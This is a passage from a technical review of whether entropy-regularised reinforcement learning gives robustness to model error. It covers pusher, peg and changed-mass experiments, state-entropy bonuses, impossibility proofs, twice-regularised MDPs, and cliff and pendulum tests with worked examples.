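This change favours the entropy bonus because it blocks the route the agent takes most often and leaves the others open. The researchers placed the obstacles to have this effect, so the result does not show how often randomly placed obstacles would favour the bonus.

In another task, a robot arm had to press a button that seemed to be closer or further away than in training. The agent with the bonus, at λ = 10, was again more robust. The researchers created the change by altering the agent's observations, so this test, which used only ten episodes, was of observation error, like Tiger.

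The researchers also moved the puck varying distances in a random direction after 20 steps, and ran each policy 100 times per distance. Policies at every temperature did well when the puck was not moved, but only the policy with the highest temperature remained robust to larger displacements.

The highest temperature reduced performance only slightly on the undisturbed task, which is encouraging. This result may be specific to pushing a puck, where an agent can correct a poor push with the next one but cannot correct a step into a failure cell in the same way. The useful temperature also varied widely between tasks. The pusher agent that avoided the obstacle had a temperature a thousand times lower than the button agent's.

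**Changed masses.** Three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, trained with one body mass and then ran with others. The test also included two robust methods, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which train the agent against a second player that disturbs it. The researchers trained the entropy-regularised agent with five random seeds and tested each policy for 30 episodes. With a high temperature, the entropy-regularised agent did as well as the two robust methods, and sometimes better.

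Five seeds are enough to detect only large differences. If two methods' returns vary equally across seeds, their averages must differ by about 1.5 standard deviations for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

The methods compared also differ in their underlying learning algorithm. The robust methods built on DDPG, which is older than SAC, so part of the advantage may come from SAC. Eysenbach and Levine checked this by giving the robust methods larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration. Most of these changes made little difference, but with larger networks PR-MDP became the best method on Hopper at high masses. They did not build PR-MDP or NR-MDP on SAC, which would have tested this directly.

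In the last dynamics test, a robot inserted a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the change in the hole's position that reduced each policy's performance most. In a blog post also titled *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach (2021) reports that both policies always succeeded with shifts of up to 1 cm, but that with shifts of up to 2 cm the entropy-regularised policy succeeded in 95% of trials and the ordinary policy almost never did. The paper describes the same pattern at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither policy handled larger shifts.

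This is the strongest result, because the difference is large and the search targeted each policy's weak point. The search might have missed a worse position, in which case 95% is too high. The test compared only two policies on one task, and neither had trained with a moving hole. An agent trained with the hole in slightly different places would be a natural comparison.

### Learned randomness and added noise

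In a two-dimensional navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine compared a policy trained with the entropy bonus to an ordinary policy with added noise. Delecki and colleagues' robustness experiments did not include this comparison. The agent starts near the top left, moves towards the bottom right, and incurs a penalty of 10 for entering certain regions. Eysenbach and Levine added an L-shaped obstacle for the test.

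The ordinary policy always hit the obstacle. Adding Gaussian noise to its actions sometimes got it past, but also pushed it into the penalised regions. The entropy-regularised policy was precise near those regions and varied its route only later, where there was room, so it often avoided both the regions and the obstacle.

The comparison shows that an agent should adjust its randomness to the danger around it. A softmax over ordinary Q-values would do that too, but the experiment did not include one.

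### A reward test that could hardly fail

To test robustness to changed rewards, Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four standard control tasks with λ = 0.2 and five seeds. They scored each policy under its worst-case reward, r(s, a) − log π(a | s). Agents with and without the entropy bonus earned high ordinary returns, but only those with the bonus also scored well under the worst-case reward.

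On average, this score is the ordinary return plus the policy's entropy, so an agent trained to maximise a weighted sum of the two should score well on it. The result confirms that the training worked, but we can learn little from it about the mistakes a person might make when writing a reward function.

### Evidence since 2021

No one seems to have directly replicated the peg or changed-mass experiments. Ashlag and colleagues ran a similar pusher test with 25 seeds, in which adding a bonus for state entropy worked better than policy entropy alone. Other recent work supports a weaker version of the 2021 claim.

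*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) supports the finding that higher temperatures help. The agents trained without noise on a pendulum and on Hopper. In the tests, they always took their policy's most likely action, with noise added to it. Policies trained at higher temperatures avoided failure more often but had lower ordinary returns. Since the agents did not choose at random during the tests, the benefit must have come from what they had learned to do, such as staying away from states with few safe actions.

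More entropy does not always improve robustness. In Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues' experiments with observation noise, raising the temperature to an intermediate level improved robustness in both of the chaotic systems they studied. Raising it further improved robustness in one system but reduced it in the other.

Newer robust methods have also raised the standard for comparison. *DR-SAC* (2025) adds protection against uncertain dynamics to SAC and uses plain SAC as a non-robust baseline. The paper changed the mass, length and gravity of a simulated system, and DR-SAC had the best results in every mass test. For another task, it first trained all the methods to the same return in the nominal environment, so that a difference under changed conditions could not simply reflect a policy that was already better.

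*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) tests a method based on the entropy of the whole trajectory. When body mass changed, this method earned the highest average reward over six tasks of the methods compared. The paper reports both the rewards and the percentage lost.

Researchers can also combine the bonus with explicit protection. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) credits SAC's entropy term with improving robustness, but also trains the agent against an adversary. This exposes the agent to adverse conditions during training, which the bonus alone does not do.

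## Blocked mazes, and why entropy cannot stand in for transition uncertainty

Eysenbach and Levine's pusher agent got round the blocks because it had learned several routes. The usual entropy bonus doesn't directly reward learning several routes, because it rewards random choices of action, which an agent can make while following a single route. Ashlag and colleagues therefore tested a bonus for spreading the agent's visits over many states. They also proved that neither bonus can reproduce the robust return when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

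### Random actions and varied routes

The usual bonus rewards policy entropy. The new one rewards state entropy, which measures how widely the agent spreads its time. Let d(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s under the nominal model, with later steps discounted. The state entropy is

H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log d(s),

and the agent maximises its expected return plus λ times this number. State entropy is zero if the agent never leaves one state. It reaches its maximum, log S, if the agent divides its time evenly among all S states.

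For example, suppose a path forks into two corridors of ten cells each. In every cell the agent can move on or waste a step by standing still. Reaching the end of either corridor earns a reward of 1. Each wasted step reduces the reward by 0.02, and taking the second corridor instead of the first reduces it by 0.04. The designer will accept a loss of up to 0.05 under the nominal model.

A policy-entropy bonus rewards the agent for hesitating in every cell as well as for varying its choice at the fork. At λ = 0.012, the agent wastes 19% of its steps in the corridor. This uses up nearly all of the accepted loss, and the agent takes the second corridor in only 3% of runs. A state-entropy bonus gives no reward for standing still equally often in every cell. An agent with that bonus can split its runs evenly between the corridors at a loss of only 0.02. If an obstacle then blocks the first corridor,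 half of its runs still get through.

*Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* (2019) found a similar contrast in a grid world, where the agent stayed around its starting position with policy entropy but spread out over the grid with state entropy. The aim was faster learning, not robustness.

State entropy is harder to optimise because the agent's time in one state depends on its choices in all the others, so the planner can't simply apply a softmax in each state. Ashlag and colleagues estimated the entropy from sample runs. They gave each visited state a bonus of log(1 + d), where d is the distance to the k-th nearest of the other visited states, so remote states received larger bonuses than crowded ones.

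### A wall, scattered obstacles and a moved goal

Ashlag and colleagues trained agents on an empty 8-by-8 grid, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. The agent could step forward, turn left or turn right, and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They trained each method with 25 random seeds, then changed the grid and ran each policy for 200 episodes.

| Change | Details | Which agents did best |
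|---|---|---|
| Long wall | Six cells in a random column | State entropy, by a clear margin |
| Scattered obstacles | Seven random cells | Policy entropy, slightly ahead of state entropy; no bonus did poorly |
| Moved goal | Any cell except the start | State entropy, then policy entropy, then no bonus |

The paper plots success rates against the number of steps the agent may take, and gives no percentages in the text. Showing a range of step limits is sensible, because a generous limit helps an agent that wanders, and a single limit could have favoured one method. With 5,000 episodes per method, chance within episodes would make a 50% success rate uncertain by only about 1.5 percentage points either way. Differences between training runs would add to that uncertainty.

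Scattered obstacles often block an agent with one fixed route. If all 64 cells start open, seven random obstacles leave a given shortest route clear only 17% of the time. But a single sideways move usually gets the agent past an isolated obstacle, and policy entropy makes such moves common. An agent moving at random needs roughly n² steps to drift n cells, so it takes much longer to get round a long wall than a single obstacle, whereas an agent that already uses several routes doesn't need to rely on drift.

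The paper's description of the wall leaves unclear where the gaps are. The wall runs from position 1 to position 6 in its column. In MiniGrid, the software the paper uses, the standard 8-by-8 room has outer walls at positions 0 and 7, so this wall would seal off the goal and every agent would fail. If positions 0 and 7 were open instead, the wall would have a gap at each end. Because turning takes a step, the quickest routes follow the edge of the room and turn once, so they would always pass through a gap, and the ordinary agent would probably not have failed. The results are easier to understand if the wall had a gap at only one end.

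State entropy helped most in the moved-goal test when the new goal was far from the old one, but moving the goal changes only the reward, not the transitions. Ashlag and colleagues prove that a state-entropy bonus gives exact protection against a certain set of reward changes, just as policy entropy does for a different set. With state entropy, the adversary responds to where the agent spends its time, rather than to its choices within each state as with policy entropy. At a low λ, the adversary can lower the reward in each state by at most the budget ε. As λ grows, only the average reduction over all states has to stay below ε, so the adversary can concentrate the reductions in a few states.

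### The pusher again

The pusher test used three blocks of the same width as Eysenbach and Levine's, in different positions between the puck and the goal. A run succeeded if the puck ended within 0.1 of the goal. Runs succeeded substantially more often with a bonus for state entropy, measured over the puck's two coordinates, than with a bonus for policy entropy or no bonus.

In the runs that Ashlag and colleagues plot, policy entropy added variation mostly along a single route, whereas Eysenbach and Levine's agent learned several routes with the same kind of bonus. Policy entropy can therefore lead an agent to learn several routes, but it doesn't reliably do so. The experiments differed in learning algorithm (PPO with a recurrent network in 2025, SAC in 2021) and in block positions, though both placed the blocks on the agent's best path, which favours varied routes.

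The state-entropy agents were also trained with some policy entropy, because training was unstable without it. To find out which bonus mattered, Ashlag and colleagues took a policy trained with both and trained it for two million more steps with state entropy alone. The policy entropy fell considerably, but the agent kept its return and state entropy, and did about as well against the obstacle as before. This is good evidence that the varied routes made the agent robust.

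### Choosing the temperature by its cost

For each type of bonus, Ashlag and colleagues chose the largest weight that reduced performance on the unchanged task by less than 5%. This rule sets the temperature without using the robustness test results, unlike Delecki and colleagues' choice of the best of 30 temperatures. It also limits how much performance under the nominal model a method can give up for robustness.

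The rule works well in the earlier choice between a short route, a long route and a failure cell. It gives λ ≈ 0.19, and at a slip probability of 0.3 the agent gains 0.136, compared with about 0.17 at the best temperature. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would multiply the chosen λ by ten and leave the policy unchanged.

A percentage loss means less when returns can be negative or close to zero. Even for positive returns, the rule doesn't make the losses equal. If the experimenters try only a few weights, one method may lose 1% and another 4.9%. The rule also assumes that more entropy is better within the accepted loss.

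A sweep of the state-entropy weight in the pusher task supports that assumption. As the weight rose, the agent succeeded more often against the obstacle, until further increases made little difference. Ashlag and colleagues connect this plateau to their proof that the set of reward changes grows with λ towards a limit. The connection is loose, since the obstacle changes transitions rather than rewards. A simpler explanation is that once an agent divides its runs fairly evenly among the workable routes, a larger bonus changes little. Success would eventually fall, because a large enough weight would make the agent ignore the goal.

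### The number of runs behind each estimate

State entropy helped only when it was estimated from enough runs. In the pusher task, Ashlag and colleagues divided each batch of 32 runs into groups and estimated the entropy separately in each group. With very small groups, state entropy could do worse than policy entropy, and with groups of four its confidence band still overlapped the policy-entropy average. Performance on the unchanged task was almost the same for every group size, so a designer who tested only that task would not notice the problem.

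In the fork, an agent that chooses between two ten-cell corridors by coin toss has a true state entropy of log 20 = 3.00. But each run covers only ten cells, so an estimate from a single run is log 10 = 2.30. An agent that always takes the same winding route of twelve cells gets log 12 = 2.48. The single-run estimate is therefore higher for the fixed detour than for the coin toss, even though only the coin toss protects against a blocked corridor. Two runs per estimate are enough to reverse this order, because half of the pairs include both corridors, which raises the coin toss's average to 2.65.

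Ashlag and colleagues also give a statistical reason. If the state has D dimensions, the error in the entropy estimate shrinks like n^(−1/D) with n runs, compared with n^(−1/2) for the expected return. With ten dimensions, halving the error would take about a thousand times as many runs. The pusher estimate used only two dimensions, where the two rates are equal, so the bias towards long fixed routes is probably the better explanation there.

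### Why no such bonus can equal the robust return

These experiments show that an entropy bonus can help with some changes in transitions. However, Ashlag and colleagues prove that maximising return plus a bonus cannot be the same as maximising the robust return over a set of transition models if the bonus depends only on the policy and the nominal transitions. The theorem covers both kinds of entropy.

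Let Ω(π, T) be the bonus, and suppose that for every reward function

robust return of π = nominal return of π + Ω(π, T).

The proof needs only one reward function:

1. Give every action in every state the same reward c.
2. The agent's return is then c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), wherever its actions take it.
3. Changing the transitions changes nothing, so the worst model gives the same return as the nominal one.
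4. The equation therefore requires Ω(π, T) = 0.
5. The bonus doesn't depend on the reward, so it must also be zero for every other reward function.

Entropy fails this test. With γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.1, an agent that chooses evenly among four actions collects a total entropy bonus of 2.77. If every reward is 1, its return is 20 under every transition model, but its soft value is 22.77. This argument treats ending a run early as moving to a state with zero reward, so a constant reward of 1 also means that no mistake can end the run.

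If we multiply all the rewards by ten, the return the agent can lose to a given model error also grows tenfold, but the entropy bonus stays the same. A correct adjustment for model error has to depend on the size of that potential loss, which entropy does not measure.

This is compatible with a lower bound on the robust return, such as the one for policy entropy, because a lower bound doesn't have to be close. Ashlag and colleagues prove one for state entropy. With λ = 1, the average reward per step under every allowed model is at least

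exp(average log reward + H(d) − log S − ε).

Suppose that every reward is 1 and the agent divides its time evenly among 10 of 64 states. Even with a budget of ε = 0, the bound guarantees an average reward of only 10/64 ≈ 0.16, while the actual average is 1. The bound is true, but the gap does not measure harm from a wrong model, because no model could lower the reward here.

Ashlag and colleagues also show that adding policy entropy to this bound lowers the guarantee without enlarging the set of models it covers. The bound may be far from the true worst case, and policy entropy often helped in their experiments, so they don't conclude that policy entropy is harmful.

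The impossibility theorem concerns the value of a policy, but a planner only needs to find the right policy, so an entropy bonus may still happen to select the most robust policy in a particular problem. It can't do so reliably at a fixed temperature, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the most robust policy unchanged but moves the softmax policy closer to the ordinary plan.

### How entropy can worsen the worst outcomes

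An agent can also get a low return by chance, even when its model is right. A common measure of this risk is the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction β of runs, such as the worst 10%. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for any temperature and any β between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which the entropy bonus lowers this average by as much as we like.

Their proof uses a choice between a safe return and a gamble with almost the same average. Suppose the safe option returns 1, and the gamble returns −100 with probability 0.1 and 12.21 otherwise, for an average of 0.99. An ordinary planner always takes the safe option. At λ = 0.1, the softmax policy takes the gamble 47.5% of the time, because the two averages differ by only 0.01.

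The bonus lowers the agent's average return by 0.005. But the agent gets −100 in nearly 5% of runs, and its average return over the worst 10% of runs falls from 1 to −47. We can make this drop as large as we like, without changing how often the agent gambles, by increasing the possible loss and raising the possible win to balance it.

The ordinary planner avoids the gamble here only because the gamble's average return happens to be lower. If that average were 1.01, the ordinary planner would take the gamble every time, and its average return over the worst 10% of outcomes would be −100. The softmax agent would take the gamble 52.5% of the time, and its average over the worst 10% would be −52. Neither planner accounts for the spread of returns, so a small difference in averages determines which is more exposed. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that entropy reduces risk, but it doesn't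 establish that entropy usually increases it.

### A penalty that depends on the values

The impossibility theorem leaves room for an adjustment that depends on the reward. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, had already derived one. In each state, they let an adversary add an error to every nominal transition probability. The squares of these errors may add up to at most β², where β is called the radius. The robust value of a policy then satisfies

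V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s)Q(s, a) − γβ‖V‖‖π(· | s)‖.

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of all states, ‖π(· | s)‖ is the same quantity for the action probabilities in state s, and Q is computed from the nominal transitions and the robust values V. The method is called "twice regularised" because the penalty depends on both the policy and the values. If the rewards are also uncertain, a further penalty proportional to ‖π(· | s)‖ accounts for that uncertainty.

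The formula follows from a short calculation:

1. If the error in the probability of reaching s′ after action a is e(s′, a), the expected value of the next state changes by Σₐ Σₛ′ π(a | s)e(s′, a)V(s′).
2. This is a sum of products of the errors and the weights π(a | s)V(s′). The adversary makes it as low as possible by choosing errors proportional to the weights, with the opposite sign.
3. The result is −β times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which equals ‖π(· | s)‖‖V‖.
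4. The next state's value counts with a discount of γ, which gives the penalty.

The policy term is 1 if the agent always takes the same action and 0.5 if it chooses evenly among four. Random choices therefore reduce the penalty, much as they increase an entropy bonus. Unlike the entropy bonus, the penalty scales with the rewards, so if all the rewards grow tenfold, the penalty does too.

### Probability that disappears

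This penalty still fails the constant-reward test. If every reward is 1, the values are not zero, so the penalty isn't zero either. This happens because Derman and colleagues' adversary can lower all the transition probabilities at once, so that they no longer sum to one.

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, correct this by requiring the errors for each action to sum to zero. The spread of the value function then replaces its size, ‖V‖, in the penalty. The spread is the size that remains after subtracting the average value from each state's value. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same correction. If all states have the same value, the spread is zero and the penalty disappears, as it should by the constant-reward argument.

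A two-state problem shows the difference. Suppose the states are worth 0.9 and 0.5, and an action leads to them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 0.05, and let the agent always take this action. Derman and colleagues' adversary changes the probabilities to 0.756 and 0.176, so about 7% of the probability disappears. With Kumar and colleagues' correction, the worst change moves 0.035 of the probability from the better state to the worse one.

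| Penalty based on | Values 0.9 and 0.5 | Values 10.9 and 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the value function | 0.046 | 0.681 |
| Spread of the value function | 0.013 | 0.013 |

In the last column, the value of each state is 10 higher, as it would be under the nominal model if every reward were 1 higher. The possible harm from a wrong transition is unchanged because it depends only on the difference between the two values, but the original penalty is about fifteen times larger.

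In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, an extended version of their work, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) say that the correction gives less conservative policies but takes more computation. Since real transition probabilities always sum to one, the spread is the better measure of what the agent could lose.

### How small the errors must be

Derman and colleagues' convergence proof also requires the radius β to be less than (1 − γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states. With γ = 0.95 and a 10-by-10 grid, the limit is 0.0053. A slip probability of 0.3 moves 0.3 of the probability from the intended cell to the current one, which needs a radius of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 for that action alone. This is 80 times the limit, so the proof only covers errors much smaller than those in the slip experiments.

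Another part of the condition in effect requires β to be no larger than the smallest transition probability in the state. A nominal model without slips contains probabilities of zero, so the condition allows no uncertainty. The condition is sufficient for the proof but may not be necessary in practice.

Kumar and colleagues face a related difficulty. They exclude next states that no action can reach under the nominal model, because a model error should not let a robot jump across the grid. But in the middle of a no-slip grid, this rule also excludes staying in place. A designer worried about slips has to either include at least a small slip probability in the nominal model or list staying in place as a possible outcome.

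### When the best robust policy is random

Both methods assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, so the error in one state does not restrict the error in another. A planner can then find the worst case one state at a time. Without this kind of assumption, solving a robust MDP can be NP-hard.

There are two common versions, and they differ in how the adversary treats the actions within a state.

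**(s, a)-rectangular sets.** The adversary chooses the error for each action separately. Each action then has its own penalty, and Kumar and colleagues' robust value is

V(s) = maxₐ [Q(s, a) − γβ(s, a) × spread(V)].

As with a known model, a random policy only averages these values, so one fixed action per state is always enough.

In an s-rectangular set, the adversary has one budget for all the actions in a state and must divide it before knowing which action the agent will draw. Randomising can help, because an adversary that puts its whole budget on one action leaves the others intact. Grand-Clément's fair-coin example is of this kind, because the two actions' errors are linked so that exactly one action is bad. If each could be bad independently, the worst model would make both bad and the coin would be useless.

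Kumar and colleagues work out the best random policy for s-rectangular sets. Let σ be the adversary's budget after multiplying it by γ and the spread of the values. With the squared-error measure used above, the robust value x solves

Σ (Q(s, a) − x)² = σ²,

where the sum includes only the actions with Q-values above x. The agent chooses each of these actions with probability proportional to Q(s, a) − x, and it never takes the rest.

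The earlier choice between the short route (0.95), the long route (0.80) and the failure cell (−1) shows how this differs from a softmax. With σ = 0.3, the best policy takes the short route 69% of the time and the long route the other 31%, for a robust value of 0.677. Always taking the short route would guarantee only 0.65. If σ were below 0.15, the difference in value between the two routes, the best policy would always take the short route. It would enter the failure cell only if σ exceeded 2.65, whereas the softmax policy at λ = 1 enters it 7% of the time.

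Even an s-rectangular set doesn't always require a random policy. If the adversary's limit applies only to the largest single error, the adversary can damage every action fully at the same time. Kumar and colleagues show that the best policy is then the ordinary one, and the penalty is the same whatever the agent does.

Poor grip doesn't fit neatly into either version, because one slip probability affects every cell and every move. A designer can enclose this case in a rectangular set by letting the slip probability vary from cell to cell. If the adversary can also choose it separately for each move, an agent that sees its position has no need to randomise, so an entropy bonus would add randomness that the robust solution doesn't have.

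### Computing time and tests

The main practical advantage of Derman and colleagues' formula is speed. A general robust planner solves an optimisation problem to find the worst model every time it updates a value, while the twice regularised planner only computes a penalty. Derman and colleagues compared the two on a 5-by-5 grid with goals worth 1 and 10, using an (s, a)-rectangular set:

| Task | Ordinary | Twice regularised | General robust method |
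|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a uniformly random policy | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Finding the best policy, one evaluation step per round | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
| Finding the best policy, four evaluation steps per round | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98.1 s |

In the first task, the twice regularised and robust methods computed the same values, but the twice regularised method's penalty formula was 2,740 times faster because the robust method called a general solver at every update. Faster algorithms exist for particular uncertainty sets. Kumar and colleagues find that robust planning with their sets takes about as long as ordinary planning, apart from logarithmic factors.

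The 2023 paper extends the method to agents that learn without a model. In one test, a simulated Mars rover had to cross a 10-by-10 grid without hitting rocks. It trained with moves that always worked, then faced an increasing chance of moving in a random direction. The twice regularised agent performed about as well as a robust agent, and the random moves affected both less than they affected the ordinary agent. The twice regularised agent trained in about 4 seconds, while the robust agent took more than 2 minutes. The radius was 0.01 even though the nominal moves were deterministic, so the method worked outside the conditions of the planning proof.

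Derman and colleagues also trained neural-network versions on three simulated control tasks and changed physical properties such as gravity and mass. Again the twice regularised agents did about as well as the robust ones, and both usually did better than the ordinary agents. All three did about equally well when the pole's mass changed in Cartpole, a balancing task. The twice regularised agent had its largest advantage over the robust one when gravity changed in Mountaincar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. But it had also done best in the original task, so part of that advantage may come from better training.

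These tests show that an agent can become more robust without acting more randomly. With the (s, a)-rectangular sets used here, the value-dependent penalty changes which action the agent prefers, but the best policy still takes a single action in each state. None of the tests included an agent with an entropy bonus, so they don't show how much return a designer would gain by replacing the bonus with this penalty.

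## Cliffs and precise manoeuvres: when entropy avoids failure and when it invites it

Like the twice regularised agents, an agent trained with an entropy bonus can become more robust even if it always takes its most likely action instead of choosing at random. The bonus still draws it towards states where many actions are about equally good. Such states are often far from danger, but an agent that has already failed is also in such a state, because its actions no longer make any difference. Two studies from 2025 each examine one of these cases.

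### Viable actions

*Viability of Future Actions* considers tasks with failure states that the agent must never enter. A state is viable if some policy starting there can avoid failure forever, and an action is viable if it leads to a viable state. A car that is too close to a wall to stop hasn't crashed yet, but its state is no longer viable.

In a state with k viable actions, a policy that takes only those actions has an entropy of at most log k. With four actions, this limit is 1.39 in open space and 1.10 beside a cliff, where one move leads over the edge. The agent can therefore lose up to 0.29λ in entropy bonus on each step along the edge. It also loses a little entropy further away, because it makes moves towards the edge less likely, but this effect fades with distance.

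Rewarding the agent for the number of viable actions would not work as well. Suppose a state has four viable actions, three of which lead onto a narrow ledge. By that count, the state is as safe as open ground. Policy entropy distinguishes the two, because an agent that chose evenly would usually end up on the ledge, where its entropy is low, and an agent that favoured the fourth action would give up entropy immediately.

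The paper measures robustness by the policy's expected discounted entropy, and proves that this can only rise with the temperature. Let J₁ and E₁ be the expected return and entropy of the best policy at λ₁, and J₂ and E₂ those of the best policy at a higher temperature λ₂. Each policy is the best at its own temperature, so

J₁ + λ₁E₁ ≥ J₂ + λ₁E₂

J₂ + λ₂E₂ ≥ J₁ + λ₂E₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(E₂ − E₁) ≥ 0, so E₂ ≥ E₁. The first line then gives J₂ ≤ J₁, so the return under the nominal model cannot rise. The evidence that an agent with more entropy tolerates more noise comes from experiments, not from this proof.

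### A cliff with a fence

The first experiment uses a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, three cliff cells lie to its right, and the whole right-hand column is the target. Every move outside the target costs 1, and γ is 0.95. In the fenced version the agent cannot move into the cliff, so the only sign of danger is a missing action.

*Viability of Future Actions* shows the most likely path at temperatures of 1, 4 and 8. As the temperature rises, the path moves away from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target. At these temperatures, a step beside the cliff forgoes up to 0.29, 1.15 and 2.30 in entropy bonus, while an extra move costs 1. The possible routes have these returns:

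| Route to the target | Moves | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Directly above the cliff | 5 | −4.52 |
| One row higher | 6 | −5.30 |
| Two rows higher | 7 | −6.03 |
| Along the top | 8 | −6.73 |

The penalty is 0.77 for the first extra row of distance and 2.21 for the largest detour. When the researchers removed the rewards and left only the entropy bonus, the most likely path from the left side led to the top-left corner instead of the target. A very high temperature can therefore stop the agent from finishing its task.

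The detour depends on the λH term in the soft value. A planner that only averaged Q-values, as ERPBVI's published backup does, would gain nothing from a fourth action. It might even slightly prefer the fence, because the missing downward move would only have wasted a step.

### What a penalty has to do

Most real cliffs have no fence, so the paper also tests a version in which the agent can fall and receives a penalty p. In ordinary planning, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy completely safe. No finite penalty can do this with an entropy bonus, because the softmax gives every action some probability. The paper instead proves two weaker results. The softmax policy approaches the one for the fenced version as the penalty grows, and the most likely action is always viable above some finite penalty.

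The penalty needed to make falls rare grows with the temperature. For a fatal move to be a thousand times less likely than the best one, their soft values must differ by λ log 1000 = 6.9λ, which is 6.9 at λ = 1 and 55 at λ = 8. The experiment used penalties of 10, 15 and 100, so the two smaller ones are well below the gap required at λ = 8.

What happens after a failure also matters. In the cliff grid, an agent that falls stays there forever but keeps collecting the entropy bonus, which totals λ log 4/(1 − γ) = 27.7λ. An agent that reaches the target collects the same bonus, so only the penalty makes the cliff a worse place to end up.

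In the paper's two robot tasks, a failure ends the run, and the agent loses all later entropy bonuses. For continuous actions, entropy is defined with an integral instead of a sum, and a uniform distribution over a range of width w has entropy log w. The pendulum agent chooses a torque between −2 and 2, so its entropy can be up to log 4 = 1.39 per step. With γ = 0.99, it can lose up to 139λ in future bonuses by falling, which at λ = 1 is more than the explicit penalty of 90.

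This extra deterrent disappears if the agent must act very precisely. The entropy of a choice within a range narrower than 1 is negative, so each further step reduces the agent's soft value, and ending the run would stop the decline.

### Why run the most likely action

Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal action at each step leaves an agent only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The researchers therefore trained stochastic policies but tested each policy's mode, so the agent always took the most likely action. Many designers deploy trained policies this way.

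Testing the mode also separates the effect of planning with the bonus from the effect of acting at random. But a robot that has lost track of its position can then no longer recover by making a random move.

### A pendulum and a hopping robot

The researchers trained SAC agents without noise at ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1, with 25 random seeds for each. They then tested each trained policy in 100 runs, adding a random disturbance between −ε and ε to every action, and counted the runs in which the agent never failed.

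**Pendulum.** The agent starts with the pendulum upright and earns more the closer it gets to an angle of 40°. It fails at 90°. In the standard simulator, the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum still beyond about 24°, so the agent has to decide how close to that limit to go. Holding it at 20° takes 1.7 of the 2 units of torque and leaves only 0.3 for corrections. At 5° the agent has 1.6 to spare. At higher temperatures, the agents kept the pendulum closer to upright, and they avoided failure more often:

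| λ | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1.2 | ε = 1.6 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 45% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 61% |

At ε = 1.2, raising the temperature λ from 0.1 to 0.3 turns almost certain failure into almost certain success. Most of the benefit comes by λ = 0.5.

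**Hopper** is a one-legged robot that earns rewards for staying upright and moving forward, and fails if it leaves a set of healthy postures. Each of its three joints takes an action between −1 and 1.

| λ | No noise | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 76% | 44% | 19% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 99% | 82% | 54% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95% | 70% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% | 58% |
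| 1.0 | 89% | 85% | 85% | 78% | 60% |

The trend is the same, but training runs differed widely. At ε = 0.8 and λ = 0.8, the standard deviation across seeds was 43 percentage points. The 53-point gap between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.8 at that noise level is still about six standard errors. The apparent dip between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.5 at ε = 0.6 is only 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

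At higher temperatures the robot hopped more slowly, and some agents learned to stand still. Standing still counts as a success here because the robot avoids failure, so the success rates overstate how well the agents could do their task.

Without noise, we estimate that this caution could lower the pendulum's return by at most about 81. This assumes that the angles in the reward are in radians, as is usual in this simulator, so that 200 steps at 24° would return about −16 and 200 steps upright about −97. A fall subtracts 90, so without discounting, an agent that fell at once would score slightly better than one that stood upright throughout. A designer who cares about avoiding failure would prefer the upright agent, but its gain under mismatch, measured in return, could be zero or negative.

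The study lacks an obvious comparison with an agent trained with noise. Sutton and Barto's textbook, from which the researchers adapted the cliff, showed that a learning agent keeps away from the edge if it accounts for its own random moves during training. An agent trained with disturbances of the expected size could learn how far to stay from the limit, without a designer having to find the right temperature.

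### When the agent prefers a lost position

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show how the same preference for freedom of choice can make an agent fail. In their smallest example, the agent chooses two numbers in turn, each between −1 and 1. If the first number is negative, the agent moves to a good state. Otherwise, it moves to a bad state. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other number earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

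An ordinary planner goes to the good state and earns 1. A soft planner computes each state's value from

V = λ log ∫ exp(Q(a)/λ) da.

At λ = 1, the two values are

good state: log(0.2e¹ + 1.8e⁻²⁰) = −0.61

bad state: log(2e⁻¹) = −0.31

The bad state has the higher soft value, so the planner prefers it. With γ = 0.99, the two first choices are worth −0.603 and −0.304, as Zhang and colleagues report. They discount the step from the first decision to the second but not the final reward. Discounting the final reward too would change the state values to −0.62 and −0.30 but would not change the preference.

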